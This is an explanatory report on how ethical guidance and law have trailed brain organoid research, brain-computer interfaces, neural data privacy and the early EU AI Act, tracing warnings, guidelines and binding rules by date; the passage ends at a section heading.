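In September 2026 Kaganovsky and colleagues, with Pașca again on the team, used mice they had genetically altered so that much of the cortex and hippocampus never developed, and grew human organoids in the empty space. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on human derived brain organoids in mice*, Simon Schäfer of the Technical University of Munich said the team had documented connections between human and mouse cells well, but had not proved that the graft worked as part of the brain. Its activity still resembled that of immature tissue. The team had taken bioethical advice beforehand and set up an outside committee that included patient representatives. The philosopher Lavazza (2026) published an ethical response, *When sentience becomes a moving target*, within three weeks, so commentary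 hardly lagged in this case.

Much of the concern is that the animals might suffer in new ways that their keepers fail to recognize. *Next‐Generation Strategies for Neural Repair and Regeneration* reports no abnormal behaviour after transplants into regions involved in learning and cognition, but most studies have put the tissue in motor or sensory areas, where it is less likely to affect higher functions. Reassuring results from those studies are weak evidence about how a mouse with a largely human cortex would fare.

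The best-known experiment linking neurons to a computer used a flat layer of cells rather than an organoid. In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues at Cortical Labs, a company in Melbourne, grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons over a grid of electrodes. Some electrodes stimulated the cells in a pattern that encoded the position of the ball in the video game *Pong*. A computer moved the paddle according to the cells' activity elsewhere on the grid. The cells received a predictable signal after a hit and a random one after a miss. Within five minutes, their rallies had become longer than those of control cultures.

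Kagan and colleagues wrote in their paper's title that the neurons "exhibit sentience", by which they meant responding to sensory signals through adaptive internal processes. This definition does not require feeling. Most ethicists use "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel, for instance pain or pleasure, so the same word can describe a harmless engineering result or a serious moral problem. In 2023, Fuat Balci and other neuroscientists objected in the same journal that the claims of intelligence and sentience were unsupported.

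Meanwhile, Cortical Labs sells a computer containing living neurons for about $35,000, and the Swiss company FinalSpark rents out remote access to neural cultures for about $1,000 a month without asking customers what they intend to do. In one recent experiment, researchers converted Braille letters into electrical pulses and used machine learning to identify each letter from an organoid's response. They identified the letters correctly 61 per cent of the time with one organoid and 83 per cent when they combined several.

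### Pig brains after slaughter

In April 2019 Nenad Sestan's group at Yale reported an experiment on 32 pig brains from a slaughterhouse. Starting four hours after the pigs died, the researchers pumped an oxygen-carrying fluid through the brains' blood vessels for six hours. The vessels responded to drugs again, the cells resumed metabolism, and neurons in slices of the tissue could still fire. Electrodes on the brains detected none of the coordinated activity that accompanies awareness.

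To prevent coordinated brain activity, the researchers had included a drug in their fluid that dampens neural firing, and they were ready to cool the brains and give anaesthetics if such activity appeared. They had also consulted the neuroethics working group of the BRAIN Initiative. American rules on animal research did not cover the experiment, because the pigs had been slaughtered for food before it began. *Nature* published two commentaries alongside the paper. In one, Nita Farahany, Henry Greely and Charles Giattino called for guidelines on such work. In the other, Stuart Youngner and Insoo Hyun asked what might happen to organ donation if doctors came to think they could save more damaged brains.

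Ethical advice therefore came before the result was public, without any obvious harm to the science. Sestan's group could also act without a theory of consciousness. They chose a sign that most neuroscientists associate with awareness in a whole brain, and planned to suppress the activity if the sign appeared. Organoid researchers cannot simply use the same sign, because scientists learned what it means from whole brains in living people and animals.

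### Guidance without a threshold

The main early warning came in April 2018, when Farahany, Greely and 15 other scientists and ethicists, including Pașca and Sestan, published *The ethics of experimenting with human brain tissue* in *Nature*. They argued that larger and more sophisticated models would make something like sentience a less remote possibility, and that people should work out an ethical framework while the models were still simple. The article also covered transplants into animals and brain tissue kept alive outside the body, a year before the pig study was published.

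Two influential documents followed in 2021. The US National Academies released a report on 8 April, according to Heidt's *New report dissects ethics of emerging human brain cell models*. It concluded that organoids were extremely unlikely to have awareness or feel pain in the foreseeable future, but that the question should be revisited as they became more complex. In May the ISSCR, the professional body for stem-cell research, published guidelines that require expert review and continuing monitoring for transplants into animals after birth. Organoids in a dish remain exempt from specialized oversight because there is no evidence that they are conscious, according to *Transforming Brain Organoids Into Functional Platforms*. The ISSCR only tells researchers to be aware of ethical issues that may arise with more complex models, and this advice does not specify when the exemption should end.

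By 2025 some of the same scientists thought occasional reports were no longer enough. Pașca, Greely and colleagues called in *Science* for a continuing international process to monitor the field. That November they brought 70 people to Asilomar, the site of the 1975 meeting on recombinant DNA. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) describes the gap in oversight they wanted to fill. University review boards look at one experiment at a time, professional societies revise their guidelines too slowly, and no international body follows the whole field.

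The participants, who included patient advocates and journalists, agreed that oversight should be international, decentralized, adaptable and funded for five to ten years. Unlike the scientists of 1975, they set no limits on experiments, and no existing field had a limit on what anyone may grow for them to adopt. Another two to three years of work is supposed to produce a first draft of practical guidelines.

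British law does not fill the gap. The Human Tissue Act 2004 excludes material created outside the body, and the law that sets the 14-day embryo limit stops applying once scientists have turned an embryo into a stem cell line. According to a statement from Britain's Health Research Authority (HRA, 2026), organoid research falls within the authority's remit if it involves people or their tissue. Universities and other local bodies therefore make most decisions. Many do not consistently record which projects use organoids, an example of what Liu calls observational lag.

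In May 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics called legislation "premature" and recommended best-practice guidance instead. In October it announced a group of regulators, funders and tissue banks to write this guidance. According to the Council's *New UK Stakeholder Alliance on neural organoid research formed* (2026), the group's tasks include agreeing on what "sentience" means for organoids. British institutions still have no shared definition, thirteen years after the first brain organoids were grown.

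### Why the theories give no common answer

In October 2025, Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth argued in *Consciousness science* that progress in AI, organoids and other neurotechnology makes it urgent to understand consciousness. Their publisher's summary, *Scientists on ‘urgent’ quest to explain consciousness as AI gathers pace*, goes further, saying that these technologies are outpacing the science of consciousness. Someone might create a conscious system by accident, without a way to recognize it or an agreed view of how to treat it.

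Their survey of the field shows why a regulator cannot simply ask the experts. A recent count found more than 200 approaches to explaining consciousness, and four of the best-known theories disagree about what makes a mental state conscious. The last two columns of the table are inferences from those theories' core claims.

| Theory | What makes a state conscious | Could an organoid qualify? | Could an AI program qualify? |
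|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | The brain broadcasts the information to many specialized processes | Unlikely while it has so few specialized parts | Perhaps, if it has such a workspace and computation is enough |
| Higher-order | The brain also represents the fact that it is in that state | Unlikely without structures for monitoring itself | Perhaps, if it monitors itself in the right way and computation is enough |
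| Integrated information | A physical system forms a whole that one cannot reduce to its parts | Yes, at least to a small degree | Depends on the hardware, not the program |
| Recurrent processing | Signals loop back within a brain area, for example the visual cortex | Perhaps, if the other necessary conditions hold | Depends on whether feedback in software counts |

Someone who accepts the global workspace theory therefore need not worry that today's organoids are conscious, while a supporter of integrated information theory already has reason to worry. A law based on either theory would look arbitrary to people who hold the other.

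The published evidence does not settle the dispute, partly because of how researchers collect it. Cleeremans and colleagues cite a database of 511 experiments, of which 239 support the workspace theory and 56 challenge it, while 125 support integrated information theory and 10 challenge it. An earlier analysis of the database found that 7 per cent of experiments tested more than one theory, and that brain scans tended to show activity wherever the experimenters' preferred theory predicted it. Mudrik (2025) also sees "still no clear path towards a unified account".

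As a remedy, Cleeremans and colleagues favour adversarial collaborations, in which supporters of rival theories agree on an experiment and on their predictions before anyone collects data. The first, which began in 2019, compared the global workspace and integrated information theories. The results did not fully match either theory's predictions, but they ruled out neither, because the experiment had not tested the theories' central claims. Four more collaborations are under way. These collaborations are better science than more one-sided experiments, but regulators still have no date by which to expect an answer.

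### What a test would have to do

Cleeremans and colleagues call for tests that could at least support an informed judgement about whether infants, unresponsive patients, animals, organoids and AI are conscious, but they offer no finished test for organoids. The most developed candidate from medicine is the perturbational complexity index. A doctor sends a magnetic pulse into the patient's cortex and records the electrical response across the scalp. A computer calculates how much the recording can be compressed. A response that stays in one place or repeats the same pattern everywhere compresses easily and scores low, while one that spreads widely and varies from place to place scores high. The index has detected signs of consciousness in some patients who could not respond after severe brain injuries.

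*Brain Organoids*, a review of the field, mentions proposals to apply this index to organoids. Researchers could measure it with electrodes, but they would not know how to interpret the score, because doctors calibrated the index on people who could later report whether they had been aware, and organoids cannot report anything. The index also measures complexity, which several theories associate with consciousness, so a high score would not reveal which theory is right. In other clinical tests, doctors ask patients to imagine something while a scanner records their brain activity, which only works if the patients understand language.

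A cautious regulator might still use such a score as a warning. If an organoid responded to a pulse with the complexity of an awake human brain, few scientists would want to continue without changing the experiment. A low score would be less informative, since a simple form of pain might not need a complex brain.

### Waiting or acting first

Many researchers think the discussion of organoid consciousness is premature. Scientists broadly agree that present organoids lack the complexity for sentience. Ishida and colleagues, a group of 30 scientists, lawyers and ethicists centred on the Asia-Pacific region, point out that organoids differ only in degree from the flat cell cultures that laboratories have used for decades without concern that they might have feelings. Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026) argue that speculation distracts from more immediate problems, such as relying on AI models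 to interpret organoid data for drug discovery. Some scientists also fear that talk of "mini-brains" will provoke a backlash and broad restrictions, which could delay treatments for conditions that animal experiments have failed to explain.

Some of the people who make these arguments have an interest in the outcome. Kagan, a co-author of Ishida and colleagues' paper, works for the company that sells computers made with neurons, and Lancaster served on the working group that advised against legislation in Britain. They also know more than almost anyone about what organoids can do, so their interest is a reason to consult other people as well rather than to dismiss their assessment.

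The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Heather Browning, by contrast, proposed in 2021 to bring organoids under the laws that protect research animals. Birch had led a review of the evidence on crabs, lobsters and octopuses that used eight criteria covering the nervous system and behaviour. The British government then extended legal recognition to these animals without waiting for scientists to agree on a theory of consciousness. However, an organoid in a dish has no body, so it cannot guard a wound or learn to avoid a shock as a crab can. Without the behavioural criteria, the remaining evidence comes from anatomy and electrical activity, and scientists with different theories of consciousness disagree about what these show.

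Koplin and Savulescu's fetal-age limit would be easier to write into law, and like the 14-day limit it would give inspectors something to check. But it is based on the assumption that an organoid and a fetus of the same apparent age have similar capacities, even though an organoid usually models only a few brain regions and has no sense organs or body.

The Nuffield Council suggests a more workable compromise. Reviewers would look for features that make an organoid a "sentience candidate", a term the council takes from Birch, and require further ethical review if they found any. Examples include complexity comparable to that of a protected animal, a connection to a body or a computer, transplantation into an embryo, or an aim such as reproducing responses to pain. A committee can check most of these without deciding what consciousness is. An unnecessary review would take some of the researcher's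 time but would be much less disruptive than a ban. However, the council has not yet said where the thresholds should be, and reviewers would miss an organoid that could feel but had none of the listed features.

### The same gap for AI

Unlike organoids, which are made of living human neurons but do very little, AI chatbots have no neurons and write fluently about feelings. What they write about themselves proves little, because companies train them on human writing full of descriptions of experience. Cleeremans and colleagues doubt that GPT-5 experiences anything, but they leave open whether the right computation could ever be enough for consciousness or whether only living things can be conscious.

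Guidance on possible AI consciousness has so far come mostly from individual researchers. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks it. In 2023 Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues listed 14 indicators of consciousness drawn from several theories, an approach similar to Birch's criteria for crabs. They found no strong candidate among the AI systems of the time. In 2025 Butlin and Theodoros Lappas proposed five principles for organizations that might create conscious systems, deliberately or not.

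Cleeremans and colleagues also advise against building conscious AI on purpose, because a company could copy a suffering program in vast numbers. They are equally concerned that people may mistake unfeeling software for conscious beings, which could make them easier to manipulate and divert care from humans and animals who can suffer. Strict precaution would reduce the first risk but increase the second, so it is harder to recommend for AI than for brain organoids, which people are unlikely to become attached to.

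### The five dates

| | Organoids in a dish, United Kingdom | Human organoids in animals, United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Technical event | August 2013 | 2018 (adult mice); 2022 (newborn rats) |
| First published warning | April 2018 or earlier | 2005 or earlier |
| First guideline | April 2021 (US National Academies); May 2021 (ISSCR) | 2011 (Academy of Medical Sciences) |
| First binding rule | None specific to organoids | 1986 (law on animal experiments) |
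| Day the rule applied | Not applicable | Before the first transplant |

The first guideline on organoids in a dish came seven years and seven months after the technical event, and three years after the call in *Nature*. For transplants, ethical discussion and regulation came first. Ethicists had discussed grafting human neural cells into primates in 2005, and anyone who wanted to put an organoid into a mouse already needed a licence under a 1986 law. The Academy of Medical Sciences' 2011 guidance recommends specialist scrutiny for experiments that might make an animal's brain more "human-like", but it does not define "human-like" or mention organoids.

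## Brain–computer interfaces and the protection of brain data

A brain–computer interface links the brain to a computer by reading or stimulating brain activity. Developers of these devices have an advantage over organoid researchers because a volunteer can tell them whether the computer decoded the right word. Academics proposed rights against mind-reading years before any machine could turn silent speech into sentences. But several groups of patients lost the use of their implants, or the support they needed, before anyone made rules about what a failing manufacturer owes them.

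### From a cursor to whole sentences

In June 2004 American surgeons placed a chip with about 100 electrodes in the brain of Matthew Nagle, who had been paralysed from the neck down in a stabbing. He was the first volunteer in the long-running BrainGate trials, though a few people had received simpler electrodes since the late 1990s. Nagle steered a cursor, opened simulated emails and closed an artificial hand by imagining that he was moving his own hand.

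Decoding speech is harder and usually takes two steps. The volunteer tries to speak while electrodes record from brain areas that control the lips, tongue and jaw. About twelve times a second, a neural network estimates the probability that the person is attempting each of 39 English speech sounds. A language model trained on ordinary text then picks the most plausible sentence. It can correct many of the network's mistakes, because the rest of the sentence usually makes clear whether a word was "bat" or "pat".

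| Year and laboratory | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Wrong words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, University of California, San Francisco | 50 words | 15 | 26% |
| 2023, University of California, San Francisco | 1,024 words | 78 | 25% |
| 2023, Stanford | 125,000 words | 62 | 24% |
| 2024, University of California, Davis | 125,000 words | 32 | 2.5% |
| 2025, Stanford (silent speech) | 125,000 words | – | 26% at best |

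The Davis volunteer, a man with motor neurone disease, used his decoder for more than eight months, and by the end it got only about one word in forty wrong. The volunteers had different illnesses, and the Davis system was slower than Stanford's, so the table does not show steady improvement. The Davis team used four chips of the same basic type as Nagle's, with 256 electrodes in total, so much of the improvement since 2004 probably came from better software and from placing the electrodes in speech areas. In *Sensory Restoration via Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review of 31 key publications, Tran (2026) describes the best implants as close to conversational speed.

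The Stanford experiment of 2025 is the most important one for privacy. Four volunteers imagined sentences without trying to say them, and at best the decoder got 74 per cent of the words right. It could also pick up some of the numbers that volunteers counted in their heads when nobody had asked them to communicate anything. As safeguards, the researchers trained one decoder to ignore silent speech and built another that stayed off until the user imagined an unusual pass phrase, which it recognized more than 98 per cent of the time. For this risk, they published technical safeguards together with the evidence, but no law requires manufacturers to adopt them.

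Companies began moving the implants out of university laboratories. Elon Musk's company Neuralink put its first device in a human in January 2024. Within weeks many of its electrode threads had slipped out of the brain, and engineers recovered much of the lost performance by changing the software. Its rival Synchron avoids open brain surgery by threading electrodes through a blood vessel. In November 2025 the American regulator allowed a third company, Paradromics, to begin a trial of a speech implant.

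*Brain-Computer Interfaces* (GAO, 2024), a technology assessment for the US Congress, reports that as of December 2024, brain–computer interface implants had helped people in trials but were not yet on the market. In March 2026, China became the first country to approve one for commercial use, according to *美国会咨询机构给脑机接口发展“支招”* (胡, 2026), which draws on a study by an American commission on biotechnology. The commission complains that American regulators are too slow to approve products. It says they have no clear approval route for these implants and may take 12 to 18 months to complete a review. It also notes that many implants malfunction after a year of use, which is a reason to be cautious about a faster route.

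There is little evidence on the long-term safety of implanted brain-computer interfaces. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, found that trials are small, that some count the same patients twice, and that few researchers have examined devices after removal. Tu proposes a common set of records, kept from before surgery until the device is no longer used, but hospitals have not yet tested it.

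### What a headset can reveal

Consumer headsets record much weaker signals. They use electroencephalography (EEG), in which scalp electrodes pick up the combined voltage of large groups of neurons, blurred by the skull. In 2009 the toymaker Mattel sold a game in which a headband controlled a fan that lifted a foam ball. Companies have since marketed headsets for meditation, gaming, sleep and concentration. The Open Knowledge Foundation's *8 recommendations to shape the future of our brain commons* (2026) warns of a significant gap between the marketing and what the products can do, and counts mind-reading among the common misconceptions.

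A 2025 experiment by Meta's researchers illustrates that gap. They asked 35 volunteers to type sentences and tried to reconstruct the text from brain recordings alone. On average, the AI model got 32 per cent of the characters wrong with a magnetic scanner, which fills a shielded room, and 67 per cent wrong with EEG. The EEG equipment was better than anything in a consumer headset.

A headset can reveal private information about its wearer without transcribing thoughts. In 2012 computer scientists showed volunteers pictures of bank cards, digits and maps while they wore a cheap headset made by Emotiv. The brain responds slightly differently to familiar images, and the researchers used this difference to reduce their uncertainty about a volunteer's bank, home area or PIN by roughly 15 to 40 per cent compared with random guessing. Employers and schools mostly want simpler information, such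 as whether a person is tired or paying attention. In 2019 a primary school in eastern China stopped using headbands that reported pupils' concentration to their teacher, after film of the classroom caused an outcry.

Recordings can also become more revealing after a company has collected them. AI is crucial to interpreting these signals, as a paper for the Council of the EU (2024) points out, and a firm that stores raw data today can analyse it again with a newer model. Users cannot give informed consent to inferences that nobody can yet make. Late rules are worse for brain data than for many other products, because a government cannot recall a recording that a company has already sold the way it can recall a faulty headset. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, an American campaign group, read the privacy documents of 30 consumer companies and found that 29 appeared to have access to users'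 neural data without meaningful limits.

### From proposed rights to state laws

Two articles published in 2017 set the terms of the debate. In April the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the lawyer Roberto Andorno proposed four human rights:

- **Cognitive liberty** is the right to use neurotechnology or refuse it.
- **Mental privacy** protects brain data from access without consent.
- **Mental integrity** protects people from harmful interference with their brain activity.
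- **Psychological continuity** protects them from unwanted changes to their personality.

In November the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, the philosopher Sara Goering and colleagues published four ethical priorities in *Nature*: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. They wanted companies to assume that users refuse to share neural data unless they explicitly agree, and governments to strictly regulate the sale of such data. Proposals like these became known as "neurorights".

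In December 2019, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology. The European Brain Council's *European Charter for the Responsible Development of NeuroTechnologies* (2025) calls it the first international standard in the field. One of the recommendation's nine principles is to safeguard personal brain data. Governments that endorse the recommendation make a political commitment but take on no legal duty.

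Chile went much further in October 2021, when it amended its constitution. The amendment requires technology to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires lawmakers to give special protection to brain activity and the information derived from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who had championed the change, later bought an Emotiv headset. With a free account, he could not export his own recordings, which the company kept in its cloud. He sued, and an appeal court in Santiago rejected his claim. In August 2023 the Supreme Court reversed that decision, ordered Emotiv to delete his data, and told the health and customs authorities to assess the device. Emotiv had argued that it could use anonymized recordings for research, but the judges held that research needs its own explicit consent.

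In April 2024, Colorado became the first American state to add neural data to its privacy law. California followed that September, and Montana and Connecticut in 2025. The laws protect users differently. Colorado requires consent, but only for biological data that a company uses or intends to use to identify someone, which a maker of meditation headsets may never do. California's law has no such condition, but it exempts small firms and lets consumers limit certain uses afterwards instead of requiring permission first. It also covers signals from nerves outside the brain and spinal cord, which Connecticut's does not. Data from a wristband that detects nerve signals on their way to the hand may therefore be protected in California but not in Connecticut.

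UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024), written by an expert group, became a recommendation that member states adopted a little over a year later, in November 2025. The final version calls for explicit consent and transparency. It advises against non-medical use in children, whose brains are still developing, and warns employers against using brain data to monitor productivity. It does not bind governments, although UNESCO's constitution obliges them to put every recommendation before their own authorities within about a year. The International Brain Initiative's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies* describes a further voluntary measure, a seal for companies that is based on the European charter and in line with the OECD and UNESCO texts.

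In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, reported on neurotechnology in police stations, courts and prisons. His recommendations, listed by the trade publication Inside BCI (2026), set no timetable. They include a ban on compulsory lie detection by brain signals and on software that claims to read thoughts or memories. If a suspect agrees to a test, Guterres wants them to have access to an independent lawyer and a right to withdraw, and he wants their consent to face the strictest scrutiny. He also asks states to limit the sale and reuse of neural data generally, because the police might obtain recordings from consumer devices.

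In September, the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, argued in Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* that rules about an individual's data miss the larger system of devices, cloud services and AI models through which companies collect and reuse recordings. Such a system could repeatedly infer a mental state, respond to it and learn from the reaction. ERA Portal Austria's *Experts call for a new approach to Neuro-AI governance* (2026) sets out the group's five recommendations, which include protecting inferences drawn from brain data as well as the data itself, and checking whether existing EU law fits these systems. The group acknowledges that many of the abilities it discusses are still unevenly developed.

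On 30 September California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1883, which bars employers from using AI surveillance tools that collect neural data or infer emotions (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The law has exemptions, including for industries subject to federal law or contracts (Employment Practices Solutions, *California Passes New AI Regulations for the Workplace*, 2026). These may leave unprotected some of the people under the most pressure to accept monitoring. Some scientists fear that AI will read soldiers' mental states before anyone can protect the data (Sternstein, *AI-powered military neurotech*, 2026).

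| Date | Text | Main demand | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2019 | OECD recommendation | Safeguard brain data and anticipate misuse | Nobody |
| October 2021 | Chile's constitution | Special protection for brain activity and data | The state, and companies through the courts |
| April 2024 | Colorado privacy law | Consent before processing | Companies that use the data for identification |
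| September 2024 | California privacy law | Right to limit use of neural data | Larger companies |
| November 2025 | UNESCO recommendation | Explicit consent; special care for children and workers | Nobody |
| August 2026 | UN Secretary-General's report | No coercive use in the justice system | Nobody |
| September 2026 | European Group on Ethics statement | Protect inferences; review EU law | Nobody |
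| September 2026 | California Assembly Bill 1883 | No AI surveillance tools that collect workers' neural data | Employers, with exemptions |

### New rights or existing law

In *International Human Rights Protection Gaps in the Age of Neurotechnology* (2022), Jared Genser, Stephanie Herrmann and Rafael Yuste of the Neurorights Foundation argue that neurotechnology exposes gaps in existing human-rights treaties and that change is needed. Sceptics answer that international law already protects privacy and gives absolute protection to freedom of thought, and that a long list of new rights could make the old ones look narrower than they are.

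Sceptics of new rights seem to be winning the argument. According to *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, a 2024 UN human-rights report and the European Parliament's research service found no evident need for such rights, and the Neurorights Foundation has removed its call for them from its website. The UN report is probably the UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024), which followed a 2022 Council resolution.

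An Indian case supports the sceptics. Since the 2000s, Indian police have used a test in which a suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about a crime, while software checks for signs that the suspect remembers the events. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that forcing someone to take a closely related test violates the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. The judges relied on an existing right, seven years before Ienca and Andorno proposed a new one. But tests with consent remain legal, and suspects may fear that refusing will make them look guilty. Guterres's recommendations on consent address that weakness.

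Chile's Supreme Court cited the new constitutional text in its judgment, but it also relied on an older law about consent to research. It might have reached the same result without the amendment, although the amendment probably encouraged Girardi to sue.

For most users, uncertainty about ordinary data law is the more pressing problem. European law gives health data extra protection, but it is unclear whether a recording of someone's concentration during a video game counts as health data. Doubt about how an old rule applies is one of the four problems that Lyria Bennett Moses distinguishes, and a short amendment or a regulator's guidance could resolve it without a new human right. Device law has a similar gap. The EU treats brain stimulators that send current or magnetic fields through the skull as medical devices even if the seller makes no medical claim, but it does not extend this rule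 to headsets that only record.

A law also achieves little if nobody checks compliance. In October 2026 the OECD published a study of 16 neurotechnology firms in six countries. The firms had dealt with medical-device regulators, but almost none reported any contact with a data-protection authority, according to LaCasse's *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*. The British data regulator plans to consult on guidance on neural data in early 2027, nearly 18 years after the first mass-market headsets.

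Laws that single out neural data can miss the same information when it comes from another source. For example, California's 2024 definition of neural data excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, so it does not cover drowsiness detected by a camera that watches a driver's eyelids. The state's new workplace law avoids part of this problem by restricting tools that infer emotions, whatever sensor they use. Restricting the inference is generally more durable than restricting one kind of data, because an employer can switch sensors much more easily than it can hide what it wants to know.

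### Patients whose manufacturers failed

In 2010, Rita Leggett, an Australian with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant that warned her when a seizure was likely. She was one of 15 people in the trial. She said the implant became part of her. The manufacturer, NeuroVista, later ran out of money, and surgeons removed the device even though she and her husband had tried to buy it.

The best-known case involved a product fully approved for sale. Second Sight made an artificial retina that gave blind people crude vision by stimulating nerve cells at the back of the eye. More than 350 people received one. The company stopped making it in 2019 and laid off most of its staff in 2020. *IEEE Spectrum*, an engineering magazine, reported in 2022 that patients could no longer get repairs, and that one man whose doctors wanted an MRI scan could not reach anyone at the company to ask whether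 the scan was safe. More than 700 people with a facial implant for cluster headaches faced similar problems when its maker, Autonomic Technologies, closed in 2019.

These failures were foreseeable. The doctor and ethicist Joseph Fins had written in 2009 that researchers who implant devices in the brain have a duty not to abandon the patient afterwards. Since 2000 the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code for research on people, had called for participants to have access to the treatments that their trial proved best. But the declaration offered little to people whose device was still unproven or whose supplier no longer existed. A group of specialists agreed on a definition of device abandonment only in 2024. It includes failing to give patients information about who will pay for later care, and withdrawing support before the end of the device's stated life.

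The law has changed even less. Since January 2025, the EU has required manufacturers to give six months' notice before they stop supplying a device if the interruption could seriously harm patients. This gives hospitals time to look for spare parts, but nobody has to supply them. In the United States, no federal rule requires a company to set money aside for patients in case it stops supporting their devices.

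Participants in implant trials have now written their own recommendations. Ian Burkhart, who regained some use of a paralysed hand through an implant and had it removed in 2021, founded the BCI Pioneers Coalition. Its members wrote *OUR BCI* with two Canadian academics over a year of online discussions and published it on 10 November 2026. It covers 13 areas, from the information volunteers receive at the start to their care after the trial. The members want research teams to put responsibilities, timelines and funding in writing. The recommendations are not currently binding, but the members want the field to adopt a binding code that ethics boards, funders and regulators can enforce.

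If companies had to support every implant for life, a start-up with ten patients and uncertain funding might never begin a trial, because it would have to guarantee decades of surgery and batteries. An industry insurance fund, or a requirement to deposit technical documents with a third party, would be cheaper and would still have helped many of Second Sight's patients.

### Rules for enhancement that nobody can buy

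On 2 November 2026, eight days before the trial participants published their recommendations, RAND Europe and the think tank Centre for Future Generations released *Governing Augmentative Brain-Computer Interfaces*. It concerns devices that would give healthy people abilities beyond the normal human range. Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026) describes the 55-page report. The report's researchers interviewed nine specialists and tested seven scenarios at a workshop, including a classroom of students wearing EEG headbands. They made nine recommendations, although they found no product on sale that reliably delivers such augmentation in real conditions and predicted no date for one.

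The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to this kind of work in "If and Then", a 2007 article on the ethics of nanotechnology. He wrote that ethicists often begin a sentence with an ability that might exist one day and end it by treating that ability as a fact that demands a response now. Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource, and thought that ethicists who devote it to implausible futures have less left for what is already happening.

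Some neuroethics fits his description. Gordon and Seth's *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement* (2024) moves from implants that might improve healthy minds to the nature of selfhood. In 2017, after NeuroVista had failed, Yuste and colleagues set four priorities, which included augmentation but not aftercare. *AI and Neurotechnology*, which compares the ethics of the two fields, lists eight recurring issues in neuroethics. It does not list patients' rights after a company closes as a separate issue, though they could fit under "well-being".

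The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that ethicists should work on whatever is morally most valuable, which may include an unlikely future with very large effects. Refusing to speculate would also leave scientists without guidance on where their research might lead. The history of brain data partly supports her. Decoding silent speech was largely speculative in 2017, but researchers had done it by 2025. By then, courts and legislatures could draw on some ideas about mental privacy.

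The RAND study also withstands Nordmann's criticism better than its subject would suggest. Its recommendations include a right to refuse a device, protection of neural data and accountability over a device's whole life. Mine workers who wear fatigue monitors could use the first two now, and Second Sight's patients lacked the third. Speculation about enhancement can therefore produce guidance that is useful today, though a reader who needs help with abandoned implants might not think to look in a study of enhancement.

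Nordmann's argument is weakest as an explanation of why aftercare came late. By 2009 Fins had identified the duty to provide it, so ethicists had not overlooked it entirely, but no funder, company or regulator was obliged to act. Guidance on enhancement places no burden on companies yet, much as the 14-day embryo limit placed none on scientists while they could not culture embryos that long. Aftercare rules would impose costs on companies that are already short of money, and the people who need the rules are few and often severely disabled.

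### The five dates

| | Brain data | Aftercare for neural implants |
|---|---|---|
| Technical event | 2004 (BrainGate implant); 2009 (mass-market headset) | 2004 (BrainGate implant); 2019–2020 (Second Sight withdraws) |
| First published warning | 2009 or earlier | 2009 or earlier |
| First guideline | 2013 (Nuffield Council on Bioethics); 2019 (OECD) | 2000 (Declaration of Helsinki, all medical research); 2024 (definition of abandonment) |
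| First binding rule | 2010 (India, police tests); 2021 (Chile); 2024 (Colorado) | 2024 (EU, notice of interrupted supply only) |
| Day the rule applied | May 2010 (India); October 2021 (Chile); August 2024 (Colorado) | January 2025 (EU) |

The first official guidance on the privacy of brain data, the Nuffield Council's 2013 report on novel neurotechnologies, came four years after the first mass-market headset. Chile's amendment came 12 years after the headset, and Colorado's law 15 years after. The first decoder with a 125,000-word vocabulary appeared in 2023, two years after Chile's amendment and one year before Colorado's law. The first binding rule on aftercare came about 15 years after Fins's warning, and it still does not guarantee anyone a replacement battery.

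## The EU AI Act and the arrival of general-purpose models

While patients with abandoned implants had almost no guidance, AI had dozens of sets of ethical principles by 2019, but none were binding. The European Union then wrote the first comprehensive law on AI, the AI Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, designed it for software with one intended use, such as ranking job applicants. ChatGPT appeared while politicians were still negotiating the text, and they added duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different things. Those duties have applied since August 2025, but the rules for high-risk uses, which the Commission planned first, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

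### Eighty-four sets of principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI. Of these, 88 per cent had appeared after 2016. Private companies issued 19 and government agencies 18, and most of the others came from universities, international organizations, professional societies and campaign groups. Ienca had also co-written the 2017 proposal for rights over brain data.

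Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents, fairness in 68, avoiding harm and taking responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all of them, and these counts overstate the agreement. Transparency meant publishing source code in some documents and explaining how a system uses data or admitting its limitations in others. Data-protection offices and nonprofits mainly proposed audits, while companies mostly suggested technical solutions. The United States and Britain together produced more than a third of the documents, and no African or South American country had issued its own.

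Critics suspected companies of publishing principles to avoid regulation. Jobin and colleagues mention this suspicion but do not test it. If that was the aim, it failed in Europe, where the principles contributed to legislation. In April 2019 an expert group appointed by the Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The guidelines listed seven requirements, and several of them, including human oversight and technical robustness, later became legal duties.

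### A law organized by intended use

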